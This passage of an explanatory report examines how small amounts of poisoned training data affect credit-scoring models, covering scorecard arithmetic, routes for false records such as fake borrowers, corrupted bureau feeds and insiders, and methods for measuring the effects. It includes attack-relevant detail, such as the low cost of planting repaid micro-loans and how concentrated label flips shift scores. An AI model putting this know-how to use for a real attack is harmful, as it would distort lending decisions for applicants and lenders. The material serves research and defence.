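# How small amounts of poisoned training data affect credit-scoring models

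## Credit-scoring models and how bad records reach their training data

A credit-scoring model is a formula that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default (fall seriously behind on repayment). Lenders fit the formula to a table of past borrowers whose outcomes they know, then use it to approve or refuse new applicants, set credit limits and price loans. False rows in this training data can therefore change the formula. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or inserting training records to change what a model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that are poisoned, and a rate of about 5% or less counts as small.

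Only a few published experiments poison loan data directly, so much of the evidence on credit-scoring models comes from other tabular data, such as census, fraud and insurance records, and from reasoning about how lenders build their models.

### The life of a loan record

When someone applies for a loan, the lender records features, the facts the model will use to make its prediction. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, lists length of employment, time at the current address, home ownership and income as typical application data. The lender usually adds data from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' histories from many lenders. Some features cover a past period, called the observation window, such as the number of late payments in the previous two years. All features keep the values they had on the day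 of the application.

If the lender refuses the applicant, there is no loan, so the row normally never gets an outcome. If the lender approves the applicant, it waits for a set period called the performance window, which lasts 12 months in this example. At the end, the lender labels the row "defaulted" if payments fell, say, 90 days behind, and "repaid" if they did not. A loan labeled "repaid" may still have years to run; the label only means that payments did not fall that far behind during the window. *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 2025) describes windows of two or three years, with one record per loan, as the usual basis for a scorecard.

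Labels can also come from outside the lender. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a nine-month study of banks and start-ups in Nairobi, found that companies building their first model often took labels from credit bureaus because they had no repayment history of their own.

Defaults are rare in most loan tables. Of 357,132 US mortgages from 2018 that Lee and Lee followed for up to 36 months, 18,271 (5.1%) defaulted, and the share for 2021 was 2.6%. Poisoned records that make up a tiny share of the whole table can therefore be numerous relative to the defaulters.

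### From a probability to a score

The model's basic output is a probability of default, *p*. The odds of repayment are (1 − *p*)/*p*, so an applicant with a 5% probability of default has odds of 19 to 1. Scorecards work with the natural logarithm of these odds, the log-odds, because effects that multiply the odds then simply add up. A lender converts log-odds into points with two constants, an offset and the number of points that should double the odds. Lee and Lee call 20 points common practice, which gives

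score = offset + (20 / ln 2) × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

The factor 20/ln 2 is about 28.85. With an offset of 600, an applicant with even odds scores 600, one with odds of 2 to 1 scores 620, and the applicant with the 5% default probability scores 685.

A lender approves applicants who score at or above its cutoff, which it sets according to how much risk it wants to take. With a cutoff of 680, an applicant who scores 685 gets the loan. If bad training data raise the model's estimate of that applicant's chance of default from 5% to 6%, the score falls to 679 and the lender refuses the loan. An applicant who scores 750 would still be approved after a drop of that size.

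### Scorecards, trees and neural networks

A scorecard is a logistic regression whose terms have been converted into points. Logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features. Before fitting the model, the developer usually cuts each feature into bins, such as income bands. To get a bin's weight of evidence, the developer divides the share of all repayers who fall in the bin by the share of all defaulters who do, then takes the natural logarithm. The regression finds one weight per feature, and multiplying that weight by a bin's weight of evidence and rescaling the result gives the bin's points. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank described this method to Mwesigwa and colleagues and called it "just simple".

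Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two such scorecards on Give Me Some Credit, a public table of 150,000 borrowers from a 2011 data-science competition. The label records whether a borrower fell 90 or more days behind on a payment, and the variable's name implies a two-year window. In both scorecards, 20 points double the odds and the offset is 600. For the first, an algorithm set the bin edges by growing a small decision tree for each feature, then selected the features one at a time. For the second, a person set the edges by hand. The points below come from the first scorecard.

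| Feature | Best bin | Worst bin | Gap in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit lines in use | 27 | −28 | 55 | 6.7 times |
| Times 90+ days late | 6 | −36 | 42 | 4.3 times |
| Times 30–59 days late | 8 | −28 | 36 | 3.5 times |
| Times 60–89 days late | 3 | −24 | 27 | 2.5 times |
| Debt payments relative to income | 8 | −5 | 13 | 1.6 times |
| Monthly income | 6 | −5 | 11 | 1.5 times |

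Income is the easiest input for an applicant to misstate, but it matters least. Other lenders report the applicant's past late payments and credit use, which matter far more.

The manual scorecard performed almost as well, with an AUC of 0.850 against 0.852 for the automated one. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. False records can affect the automated version in three ways, because the training records determine its bin edges, its choice of features and its weights. In the manual version a person decides the first two, but does so using default rates computed from the same records. Both versions require every bin to hold at least 5% of the records, which is 5,250 of the 105,000 training rows, so a few hundred planted rows cannot get a bin to themselves.

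Tree ensembles combine the estimates of many decision trees instead of using a fixed weighted sum. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether credit use exceeds 50%, and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same estimate. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the records. Boosting, commonly done with XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, adds many small trees in sequence, each trained to correct earlier errors. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier comparisons in which ensembles predict default better than traditional methods but are harder to interpret and validate.

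A neural network passes the features through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to them. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps until the error on the training records stops falling. The trained network has no points table to read, but it still outputs a probability of default, which a lender can turn into a score with the same formula. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested a plain network of this kind, and a transformer adapted to tables, on loans from the US peer-to-peer lender Lending Club.

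### Poisoning, evasion and honest error

The simplest form of poisoning is a label flip, which changes a recorded outcome, such as "defaulted" to "repaid", and leaves the features alone. Poretschkin's split of the Give Me Some Credit data has 105,000 training rows, of which 7,018 are defaulters. A poisoning rate of 1% means 1,050 rows, and if all of them are defaulters relabelled as repayers, the model loses 15% of the defaults it could have learned from. An attacker can also insert new records or change features in existing ones.

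An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse overall, while a targeted attack is meant to change the decision for one chosen applicant or group without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen outcome to any applicant whose record contains a particular feature value, called the trigger. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out that plain label flipping is inefficient for an untargeted attack, since it requires control over many records and a high share of wrong labels may arouse suspicion. They also describe how an attacker without access to the victim's model can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against that.

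Evasion alters an application at the time of scoring and leaves the training data untouched. In Poretschkin's automated scorecard, an applicant with a monthly income of 3,332 or less loses 5 points, while one whose income is missing gains 3. A low-income applicant who left the field blank would therefore score 8 points higher, which means 32% better estimated odds, if the lender accepted the form. Evasion also happens in practice. Another Kenyan bank's data scientist told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had worked out that frequent account use would raise their credit limit, and that the bank had capped the effect.

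Evasion can also put false records into training data. Someone who inflates their income to get a loan commits evasion when they apply. If the lender approves the loan and never discovers the lie, the false income enters the next training set along with the loan's outcome. By definition this is not poisoning, because the applicant only wanted the money, but it affects the regression in the same way as an identical record planted deliberately.

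Unintentional errors also enter the training table. The FDIC manual describes banks that did not report credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model might then substitute the highest balance ever drawn, which overstates how much of the available credit the customer is using and can lower the score. In Kenya, where lenders identify borrowers by phone number, a telecoms manager spoke of numbers that had passed through six or seven identities, and a new holder can inherit the old holder's default. Both errors fall unevenly across the table. The first, for example, affects every customer of a particular bank. Poisoning differs from these errors because an attacker can choose the records that change the model most.

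### How false records get in

The most obvious way for an outsider to add bad records is to create fake borrowers. The attacker applies under a stolen identity, or a synthetic one that combines real and invented details, and so controls the features as far as the lender's checks allow. An outsider usually cannot set the label directly, because it depends on what happens to the loan. Getting a "defaulted" label is profitable, since the attacker keeps the money, but a "repaid" label requires getting past the existing model, paying interest and keeping up the instalments until the outcome window closes.

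This asymmetry works against attackers with the most natural motive, which is to get risky-looking applicants approved. They need records in which such applicants repay, and those cost more to create. The cheaper records make similar applicants seem riskier, which might suit a saboteur but not someone who wants a loan.

The cost of a good label varies enormously, however. For a 12-month bank loan, it includes a year of payments on each false identity. Kenya's Hustler Fund, a government digital lending scheme, starts new borrowers at 500 shillings, about $4, for 14 days. Poisoning 1% of a table of 100,000 such loans would take about 1,000 repaid loans, or $4,000 of principal. Nearly all of that goes back to the lender, and the same cash could be reused across loans. Even at 100% annual interest, borrowing $4 for two weeks costs about 15 cents. The main expense would be identities, phone numbers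 and devices. One Nairobi start-up already treats a phone as suspicious if it has made 20 applications in ten days under four numbers. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) says that one person with AI-generated identities and a form-filling agent can now do the work of a ten-person fraud ring. TransUnion sells fraud detection and gives no measurement to support the claim, but cheaper identities would lower this part of the cost.

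Fraud statistics show that false applications are common, but not how many become training records. Experian's *Fraud Index Q4 2025* values confirmed fraudulent applications in the UK in 2025 at £1.68 billion, across products from mortgages to savings accounts. Impostors and other third parties accounted for 71% of cases. But the index counts frauds that lenders detected or prevented, and many of those applications will never have become loans. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), from the UK fraud-prevention body Cifas, reports more than 444,000 cases of all kinds in 2025, including 242,000 of identity fraud, but these include phone contracts and insurance. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 identity-fraud cases in the first half of 2026, a rise of 9%. Filings for "false identity", the category closest to an invented borrower,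 fell by 35% in the same months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026).

Bad records can also reach the training data without anyone intending to harm the model. Fraudsters take loans and disappear, and the lender records the losses as ordinary defaults. In a consultant's article, *Fraud contamination in credit risk models*, Archer (2026) argues that a "sizeable share" of recorded credit losses in UK lending is really fraud, and that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. The mechanism is plausible, but the supporting figure, £1.28 billion of fraud losses in 2025, does not measure fraud recorded as credit losses. It comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and is the total for payment fraud: stolen card details, raided accounts and people tricked into transferring money. The report's closest category to loan fraud is the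 opening of card accounts in someone else's name, with 21,141 cases and £16.1 million lost, a little over 1% of the total. Lenders have identified these cases as fraud and could remove them from the training data. No published count covers the unidentified cases, which are the ones that contaminate a model.

Archer also argues that a contaminated model learns to approve the wrong profiles, but whether it does depends on the performance window. If a fraudster defaults inside the window, the record is labelled "defaulted", and the model gives lower scores to honest people with similar features. If the fraudster pays reliably for a year, then uses all the available credit and disappears (a "bust-out"), a 12-month window produces a "repaid" label and the model learns to favour the profile. Archer points out that ordinary backtesting can miss both errors because the lender checks the model against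 outcomes that contain the same fraud.

Bureau and vendor data give an attacker wider reach, because one corrupted feed can alter features for many borrowers, possibly at several lenders at once. It can also alter labels if a lender takes its outcomes from the bureau. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists compromised third-party feeds, including credit references, among the ways to poison a financial model. A lender could corrupt a bureau's data without breaking into any system, by reporting false payment histories. Outsourced data work carries a similar risk. One team in Nairobi received 50,000 text messages from a Silicon Valley start-up and marked which ones concerned topics such as sports betting. A careless or bribed annotator in that position could alter a feature for a whole class of borrowers, but not the record of who repaid.

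Insiders have the most control for the least money. An employee with write access to the training table can choose the rows, features and labels, and can change a loan's recorded outcome without repaying anything. Cifas reports that 13% of employees said they had sold company login details to a former colleague in the past 12 months or knew someone who had. The question doesn't separate sellers from people who knew one, and it wasn't specifically about lenders' data systems, so the figure is weak evidence of how often anyone could reach a training table. It does suggest that an outsider might buy an insider's access.

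Automatic retraining shortens the time before false records affect a model. FINOS warns that fraudsters could gradually feed misleading information to systems that keep learning from new data without adequate validation. One large Kenyan bank updated its models of existing customers every month. If a lender observes each loan for 12 months before labeling it, an attacker must wait a year for a new loan's label, even with monthly retraining. With 14-day loans, the attacker could see the effect of one batch of false records within weeks and adjust the next.

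None of these accounts documents a real attack on a credit model. FINOS names no incident, and the fraudsters Archer describes are after money and damage the model as a side effect. The real cases that Cinà and colleagues cite involve other kinds of systems. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive language from its users, and a group mislabelled pictures of portable ovens to corrupt Google's image search. A lender might also struggle to recognise deliberate poisoning, since a planted borrower who defaults looks much like any other fraudster, and one who repays looks like a good customer.

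## How the effect of poisoned records is measured

Researchers have no documented attack on a lender to examine, so they poison public loan tables themselves. They train one model on clean records and another on poisoned ones, then score the same applicants with both. Two models trained on clean data also give different results for some applicants, so a difference between the clean and poisoned models isn't always due to the poison. Several common mistakes also make poison look more or less harmful than it is.

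### The basic experiment

Give Me Some Credit, the table of 150,000 borrowers behind Poretschkin's scorecards, is large enough to show the steps.

1. The researcher sets aside 45,000 borrowers as a test set before doing anything else. Their records stay clean throughout.
2. The clean model learns from the other 105,000, with every step a lender would take, including binning, choosing features and setting the cutoff.
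3. The researcher copies the training table and poisons 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the rows in each copy, which means 105, 525, 1,050, 2,100 or 5,250 records. The clean model serves as the 0% case.
4. A new model learns from each poisoned copy, again with every step from binning onwards.
5. All the models score the same 45,000 test borrowers, and the researcher compares each borrower's result with the clean model's.

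Poisoned rows can replace existing rows or be added to them. Adding rows enlarges the table, so a 5% poisoning rate takes 5,526 new records instead of 5,250 replacements. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaces rows to keep the table the same size. Each larger attack in that study includes all the replacements from the smaller ones, so the difference between two attacks comes only from the extra poison.

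The effect of a given poisoning rate depends on which labels are changed. Only 7,018 of the 105,000 training borrowers defaulted. Poisoning 5% of the rows removes three quarters of the recorded defaults if every poisoned row is a defaulter relabelled as a repayer, but increases recorded defaults by three quarters if every poisoned row is a repayer relabelled as a defaulter. Results are hard to compare unless researchers report which labels they changed as well as how many.

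The researcher also has to decide whether the lender keeps its cutoff fixed or adjusts it. If the lender keeps the cutoff at 680, poison that raises everyone's score increases the number of approvals. If the lender moves the cutoff to approve the same share of applicants as before, the poison can change which applicants are approved but not how many.

### Clean retraining and control records

Training often involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights or a random forest's resampling. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a different seed gives a slightly different model.

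*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) measured these differences on credit data by comparing 24 neural networks at a time, all trained on clean data. When only the seed varied, at least two of the 24 disagreed on 57% of the test cases in German Credit, a table of 1,000 loans, and on 8.2% in Taiwan Credit, which has 30,000 card accounts. When the networks differed only in which single training record was missing, the figures were 26.2% and 3.1%. The experiment used 800 German Credit records for training, so one missing record is 0.125% of them, close to the lowest poisoning rate in the list above.

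These figures count a test case if any of the 276 possible pairs of networks disagrees, so they overstate the difference between two particular networks. If one network differs from the other 23, 23 pairs disagree, and if the networks split evenly, 144 pairs do. Two Taiwan networks with different seeds therefore disagree, on average, on between 0.7% and 4.3% of cases. If a poisoned network changes 2% of decisions on that table, the change may be due to the seed rather than the poison.

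Retraining the clean model as many times as the poisoned one shows how much its decisions vary without poisoning. Changing only the random seed is not enough. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) also varied the features and training settings, and found that changing the seed alone understated how often equally good models disagree. For a scorecard, changing the seed would show no variation, because a standard logistic regression fitted twice to the same records gives the same weights. A better baseline replaces some genuine borrowers' records with those of other genuine borrowers. To judge a 1% attack on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the researcher would replace 1,050 random training rows with 1,050 clean rows held back from training.

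In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) call two tables of the same size "*k*-neighbouring" if they differ in exactly *k* records. They measure disagreement between equally good models by ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two of the models conflict. In one example, which predicts people's income, the method used to fill in missing values moved this share from 14% to 24%. A researcher who changes such a method between the clean and the poisoned run could therefore mistake the effect of that change for the effect of the poison.

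Clean models do not always disagree this much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend and found that similarly accurate models agreed far more often than the worst-case theory guarantees. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline disagreement between clean models on each dataset.

The choice of test cases also affects the measurement. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared methods on scientific data using three different splits into training and test sets. For one method, the share of predictions that changed between retrained models varied by as much as 5.6 percentage points from split to split. The difference between two methods, calculated within each split, varied less, by at most 3.9 points. A poisoning experiment should likewise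 use several splits, compare the poisoned model with the clean one within each, and then average the differences.

Planted records could change the model through their false labels or by adding more borrowers of a particular kind, and comparison with a model retrained on clean data cannot separate these effects. A control arm can separate them by adding the same records with correct labels. Alparslan does this by comparing wrongly labelled copies of a case with identical copies that carry the true label. Invented borrowers have no true label, so the researcher could draw their labels at the default rate of similar real borrowers.

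### Ranking, probabilities and decisions

To calculate AUC, the researcher pairs every defaulter in the test set with every repayer:

AUC = (pairs in which the defaulter has the higher estimated risk + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Calibration is about whether the probabilities themselves are right. To measure it, the researcher sorts the test applicants into bands by estimated probability and compares each band's average estimate with the share who defaulted:

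calibration error = Σ (share of applicants in the band) × |actual default rate − average estimate|

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) uses a measure of this kind alongside the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The Brier score does not require an arbitrary choice of bands.

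Neither measure compares the two models applicant by applicant. For that, let *p* be the clean model's probability of default for an applicant and *p*′ the poisoned model's, with *n* applicants in the test set:

mean change in default probability = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*′ − *p*)

Increases and decreases cancel in this average, so the mean absolute change, which ignores the signs, is a useful companion.

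For decisions, let *a* be 1 if the clean model approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses, and let *a*′ be the same for the poisoned model:

approval rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*

decision-flip rate = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*′ − *a*|

Suppose the clean model approves 60% of applicants. Poisoning changes the decision from refusal to approval for 7% of all applicants, and from approval to refusal for another 5%. The approval rate rises by only 2 points, to 62%, but the decision-flip rate is 12%. The two kinds of flip should be reported separately, because the first exposes the lender to losses and the second denies people loans.

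Such changes can leave AUC unaffected. Suppose a 1% attack on Give Me Some Credit relabels randomly chosen defaulters as repayers. About 15% of the defaults disappear from every group of similar borrowers, so a model that estimated probabilities perfectly would multiply each borrower's default probability by 0.85. The borrowers' ranking would not change, so AUC would stay the same.

The scores do change. An applicant with a 5% probability of default now gets an estimate of 4.25%, which raises the score from 685 to 690. With the cutoff at 680, everyone who used to score between 675 and 680 now gets a loan. The riskiest of them has a 6.9% chance of default, while the lender meant to accept no more than 5.9%. The average estimate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, a calibration error of one percentage point. Real models are imperfect, and their AUC would probably change a little, but the change may not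 be enough for anyone to notice.

A targeted attack can also leave AUC almost unchanged because it affects few people. The Give Me Some Credit test set has about 3,000 defaulters. If poison moved ten of them from the riskiest end of the ranking to the safest, AUC would fall by only about 0.003.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly monitor their models with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of a score or feature has moved. It divides people into bands and compares the earlier share in each band, *q*, with the current share, *P*:

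PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*)

In a poisoning experiment, *q* can come from the clean model's scores and *P* from the poisoned model's. With just two bands, approved and refused, a rise in approvals from 60% to 62% gives

PSI = 0.02 × ln(0.62/0.60) − 0.02 × ln(0.38/0.40) ≈ 0.0017

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to an earlier author. The PSI for the change in approvals is far below 0.1, which would require approvals to rise from 60% to almost 75%.

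The same thresholds apply whatever the sample size, which makes little statistical sense. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), the rule raises too many alarms in small samples and too few in large ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to find a threshold that fits the sample:

1. Draw a random sample of the right size from the original shares, as if nothing had changed.
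2. Calculate its PSI.
3. Repeat many times and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

For 10,000 applicants in two bands, a standard approximation shows that chance alone would push the population stability index (PSI) above about 0.0004 only 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.0017 would be hard to attribute to chance. For 150 applicants in ten bands, the 5% threshold is about 0.11, so chance alone would push the PSI above the customary alarm level of 0.1 more than 5% of the time.

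A more sensitive threshold also raises false alarms over changes too small to matter. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of male customers in a sample of 100,000 moves from 50% to 50.5%. Another standard test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, gives a result that chance would produce only 0.15% of the time, yet no lender would rebuild a model over so small a change. A statistical alarm shows only that the data have changed, which a new advertising campaign could cause as easily as an attacker.

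PSI also doesn't reflect which applicants are in each band. In the earlier example, 12% of applicants received a different decision, but the two-band PSI is 0.0017, the same as if only 2% had. If equal numbers had crossed the cutoff in both directions, the PSI would be zero.

### Explanations and attack success

Poison can change which features a model relies on. To detect this, the researcher ranks the features by importance in both models and calculates the Spearman rank correlation. With *k* features, where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks,

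rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*k* × (*k*² − 1))

A common measure of feature importance uses SHAP values, which divide the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the features. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over the test applicants gives one figure per feature. Ranking the features by this figure for models trained with and without the poisoned records gives two rankings, which can be compared using a rank correlation. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

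The rank correlation is 0.94 whether the two most important of six features swap places or the two least important do, though the first swap would matter far more to a lender. Studies should therefore report the importance figures alongside the correlation. They should also compare these figures with those from models retrained on clean data, because feature importance can vary even without poisoning. In the German Credit experiments in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, pairs of similarly accurate networks agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the five most important features.

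Even so, rankings can provide information that accuracy does not. Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck compared models on real and synthetic credit data in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* and concluded that predictive performance alone does not establish reliability. Baviskar reports that explanations often become unstable before AUC falls, which would make instability an early warning. That result comes from altering applications at the time of scoring, so it is only suggestive for poisoned training data.

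For a targeted attack, the most direct measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = targets whose decision changes to the attacker's choice / targets whom the clean model decided the other way

An attack's measured success rate depends on which targets are counted. If an attacker wants approvals and the clean model already approves 60% of the targets, an attack that changes nothing would have a 60% success rate if every target were counted. Alparslan avoids this by counting only cases that the model got right before the attack. The study runs a separate attack for each target and calculates AUC on the remaining test cases to check that the model's behaviour is otherwise unchanged.

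*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the success of a backdoor attack as the share of malicious rows bearing the trigger that the model classifies as harmless, and evaluates clean rows separately. On credit data, the researcher should also give the trigger-bearing applications to the clean model. A trigger such as an unusually high income may raise the score without any poisoning, and that part of the effect is evasion. Other researchers look for the smallest number of records that would change a given result, a measure that suits logistic regression particularly well.

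### Mistakes that distort the result

Poisoning a dataset before splitting it puts false labels in the test set as well as the training set. If a researcher relabels 1,500 defaulters as non-defaulters across all 150,000 rows of Give Me Some Credit, about 450 of them end up in the test set. A model with an AUC of 0.850 would then appear to score 0.846, even if the poison had not changed the model. False test labels can also inflate the score, because a model that has learned the attacker's false pattern is marked correct when it reproduces that pattern on poisoned test records.

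Oversampling can change the poisoning rate. Because defaults are rare, some developers copy the defaulters' records until they are as numerous as the repayers'. In the Give Me Some Credit training data, this means about 14 copies of each. If an attacker relabels 105 repayers as defaulters, the poisoning rate is 0.1% before oversampling and about 0.7% afterward, because the false records are copied too. If the attacker instead relabels 105 defaulters as repayers, the false records are not copied, and their share falls to about 0.05%. A researcher who poisons the data after oversampling would miss this difference.

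Many models also have settings that the developer chooses, such as the number of trees. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that performs best on a validation set taken from the training records. If those records contain poison, the best-scoring settings may be the ones that reproduce the false labels most closely, so a good validation score does not show that the model is unharmed. A realistic experiment should include this mistake because a real lender could easily make it. An experiment that tunes on clean validation data relies on trustworthy records that a real lender may not have. Running the experiment twice, once with the clean model's settings and once with settings tuned on the poisoned table, shows how much of the damage comes from tuning.

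The effects of low poisoning rates are hard to measure on small datasets. German Credit has 1,000 rows, so a 1% poisoning rate means 10 poisoned records and a 0.1% rate means one. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) uses 700 of the rows for training and 300 for testing, a common split. With 300 test rows, one changed decision moves the flip rate by a third of a percentage point. If 90 of those rows are defaulters, an AUC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than many of the effects researchers hope to detect.

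### Public credit datasets

Small tables are still common in this field. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, cite reviews showing that German Credit and a few similar tables dominate the literature, and that papers from 2016 to 2020 used an average of 2.75 datasets. Their collection contains 19 public default datasets with 1.24 million rows. The table below lists some that are useful for poisoning experiments, with the number of poisoned records at a 1% rate if 70% of the rows are used for training.

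| Dataset | Rows | Default rate | Poisoned records at 1% | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 30.0% | 7 | Loans from 1973–75, with coding mistakes |
| Taiwan Credit | 30,000 | 22.1% | 210 | Existing card accounts, not new applicants |
| Kaggle credit risk table | 32,581 | 21.8% | 228 | Origin unspecified |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6.7% | 1,050 | Only 10 features |
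| Bondora | 266,482 | 40.9% | 1,865 | Raw file includes facts recorded after the outcome |

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents the problems with German Credit in detail. The dataset is old and contains errors, and it includes only loans that the bank granted, as lenders' tables normally do. An "approval rate" measured on such a table is the share of past borrowers whom the model would approve, and poisoned records may have a different effect on the people the lender turned away.

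Information from after the lending decision is a more serious problem. Bondora, a European peer-to-peer lender, publishes loan data with 31 columns that were not available when it decided whether to lend. Liashkov and colleagues found that 30 of these columns together predict default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, whereas the 46 legitimate features reach 0.768. In a table of US small-business loans, they found that the default rate was 3.6% or 87.7% depending on whether the loan's length in months was a multiple of 12. A model trained with such columns has information that no lender could use, so its resistance to poison has little bearing on real lending.

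Different versions of the same dataset also circulate under one name. Tables of Lending Club loans range from 9,578 rows to more than 1.3 million, so a 1% attack on the smallest uses fewer records than a 0.01% attack on the largest. None of these tables is well suited to testing gradual poisoning. Liashkov and colleagues shuffle the rows because the order in the source files does not reliably show when people applied. Their benchmark can simulate a delay before outcomes become known, but not changes over calendar time.

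### Random errors in a credit table

*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) tested ten common models on the Kaggle credit risk table of 32,581 loans. After removing rows with missing values, Maurino used 80% of the remaining 28,637 for training. Maurino then used a software library to introduce errors into the training data at rates of 30% and 50%. The errors were swapped labels, duplicated rows, missing values, extreme values and random noise, and the last three affected one feature at a time. This produced more than 80 corrupted tables. Every model used its default settings.

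Maurino measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted defaulters who really defaulted) and recall (the share of real defaulters whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published results cover nine of the ten models. Five of them appear below.

| Model | Clean data | 30% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels | 30% duplicates | 50% duplicates |
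|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.826 | 0.624 | 0.236 | 0.963 | 0.968 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.558 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.962 |
| Random forest | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.212 | 0.659 | 0.660 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.474 | 0.296 | 0.677 | 0.663 |
| Support vector machine | 0.165 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.620 |

Wrong labels lowered every model's score. Duplicate records raised most scores, including a 17% increase for linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates two groups by their average features. Missing and extreme values also improved most models' scores on average, though missing values reduced the neural network's F1 from 0.666 to less than 0.03. Random noise had mixed effects.

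Maurino suggests that mild disturbances can stop models from fitting the training data too closely, but this is a doubtful explanation for the 17% rise. Linear discriminant analysis depends on the size of each group, its average features and how the features vary together, and copying rows at random barely changes any of these. Some other difference between the runs seems more likely, but Maurino reports no repeated runs that could confirm this. Maurino also describes the test data both as part of an 80/20 split and as "a clean synthetic test set".

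The results for wrong labels are easier to explain, but they have little to do with small attacks. When half of the labels are wrong at random, they are no more informative than coin tosses, so the collapse at 50% is inevitable. At 30%, a model that estimated probabilities perfectly would estimate a 5% chance of default as 32%, because 30% of the repayers are labeled as defaulters. No applicant would have an estimate below 30%, so a lender with a cutoff of 680 would refuse everyone and notice the problem on the first day.

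In this table, 30% of the training labels is nearly 6,900 records, while a 1% attack would use 229. Dividing the effect of the larger change by 30 doesn't give the effect of the smaller one, because random errors are spread across the table and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can change labels in one direction only and target the borrowers who affect the model most. The F1 score would also hardly change if an attack won approval for one applicant or a small group, because it uses a single cutoff between predicted defaulters and repayers and averages over the whole test set.

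Some experiments explicitly about poisoning also use high rates. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests label-flip rates from 5% to 20% on image data. At 5%, logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 2.4 percentage points. This report counts rates up to 5% as small, so only the study's lowest rate qualifies.

### What the attacker may change

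Experiments also differ in what they allow the attacker to do, and this can matter more than the choice of model. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show this for evasion attacks in *FraudBench*, using three fraud datasets and one of Lending Club loans. They argue that robustness depends on the evaluation protocol as well as the model.

Researchers attacked a neural network on the Lending Club data by making small changes to loan applications. At first the attack could alter any feature, and the researchers discarded impossible applications afterwards. Almost all the altered applications were impossible. For example, the monthly instalment no longer matched the loan's amount, interest rate and term. Out of a test set of about 26,800, an average of only 3.7 altered applications were valid and changed the model's prediction.

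Next, Zeng and colleagues corrected the instalment after each step of the attack, and the number of valid changed predictions rose to 2,071. When they also restricted the attack to features that a borrower could influence, such as income or loan purpose, the number rose to 2,832, more than 10% of the test set. The model and the permitted size of the changes were the same throughout, although the first result alone would have made the model seem almost immune.

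Realistic limits on an attack can raise or lower its success. On a dataset of online card payments, correcting impossible values raised the number of successful changes from zero to 94, but restricting the attack to features under a fraudster's control cut it to 4. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model uses. In a separate attack that needed no access to the model's inner workings, filtering out impossible records also changed which model looked most robust. On the card payments, the neural network ranked as the most robust without the filter and the least robust with it.

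Poisoning experiments involve the same choices, plus the choice of who controls the labels. If the attacker can write any features and any outcome, the experiment represents an insider with access to the training table. An experiment representing someone who creates fake borrowers would have to keep each record consistent, leave out features that the attacker cannot influence, and allow a "repaid" label only where the attacker could afford to repay.

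## How a few records move a logistic-regression scorecard

For logistic regression, a researcher can calculate on paper roughly how far one changed label will move any applicant's score. The calculation explains why 50 false labels can raise one set of applicants' scores by 23 points if an attacker concentrates the labels, but by only about one point if the attacker scatters them. Several attacks on linear models rely on the same calculation.

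### The effect of one label

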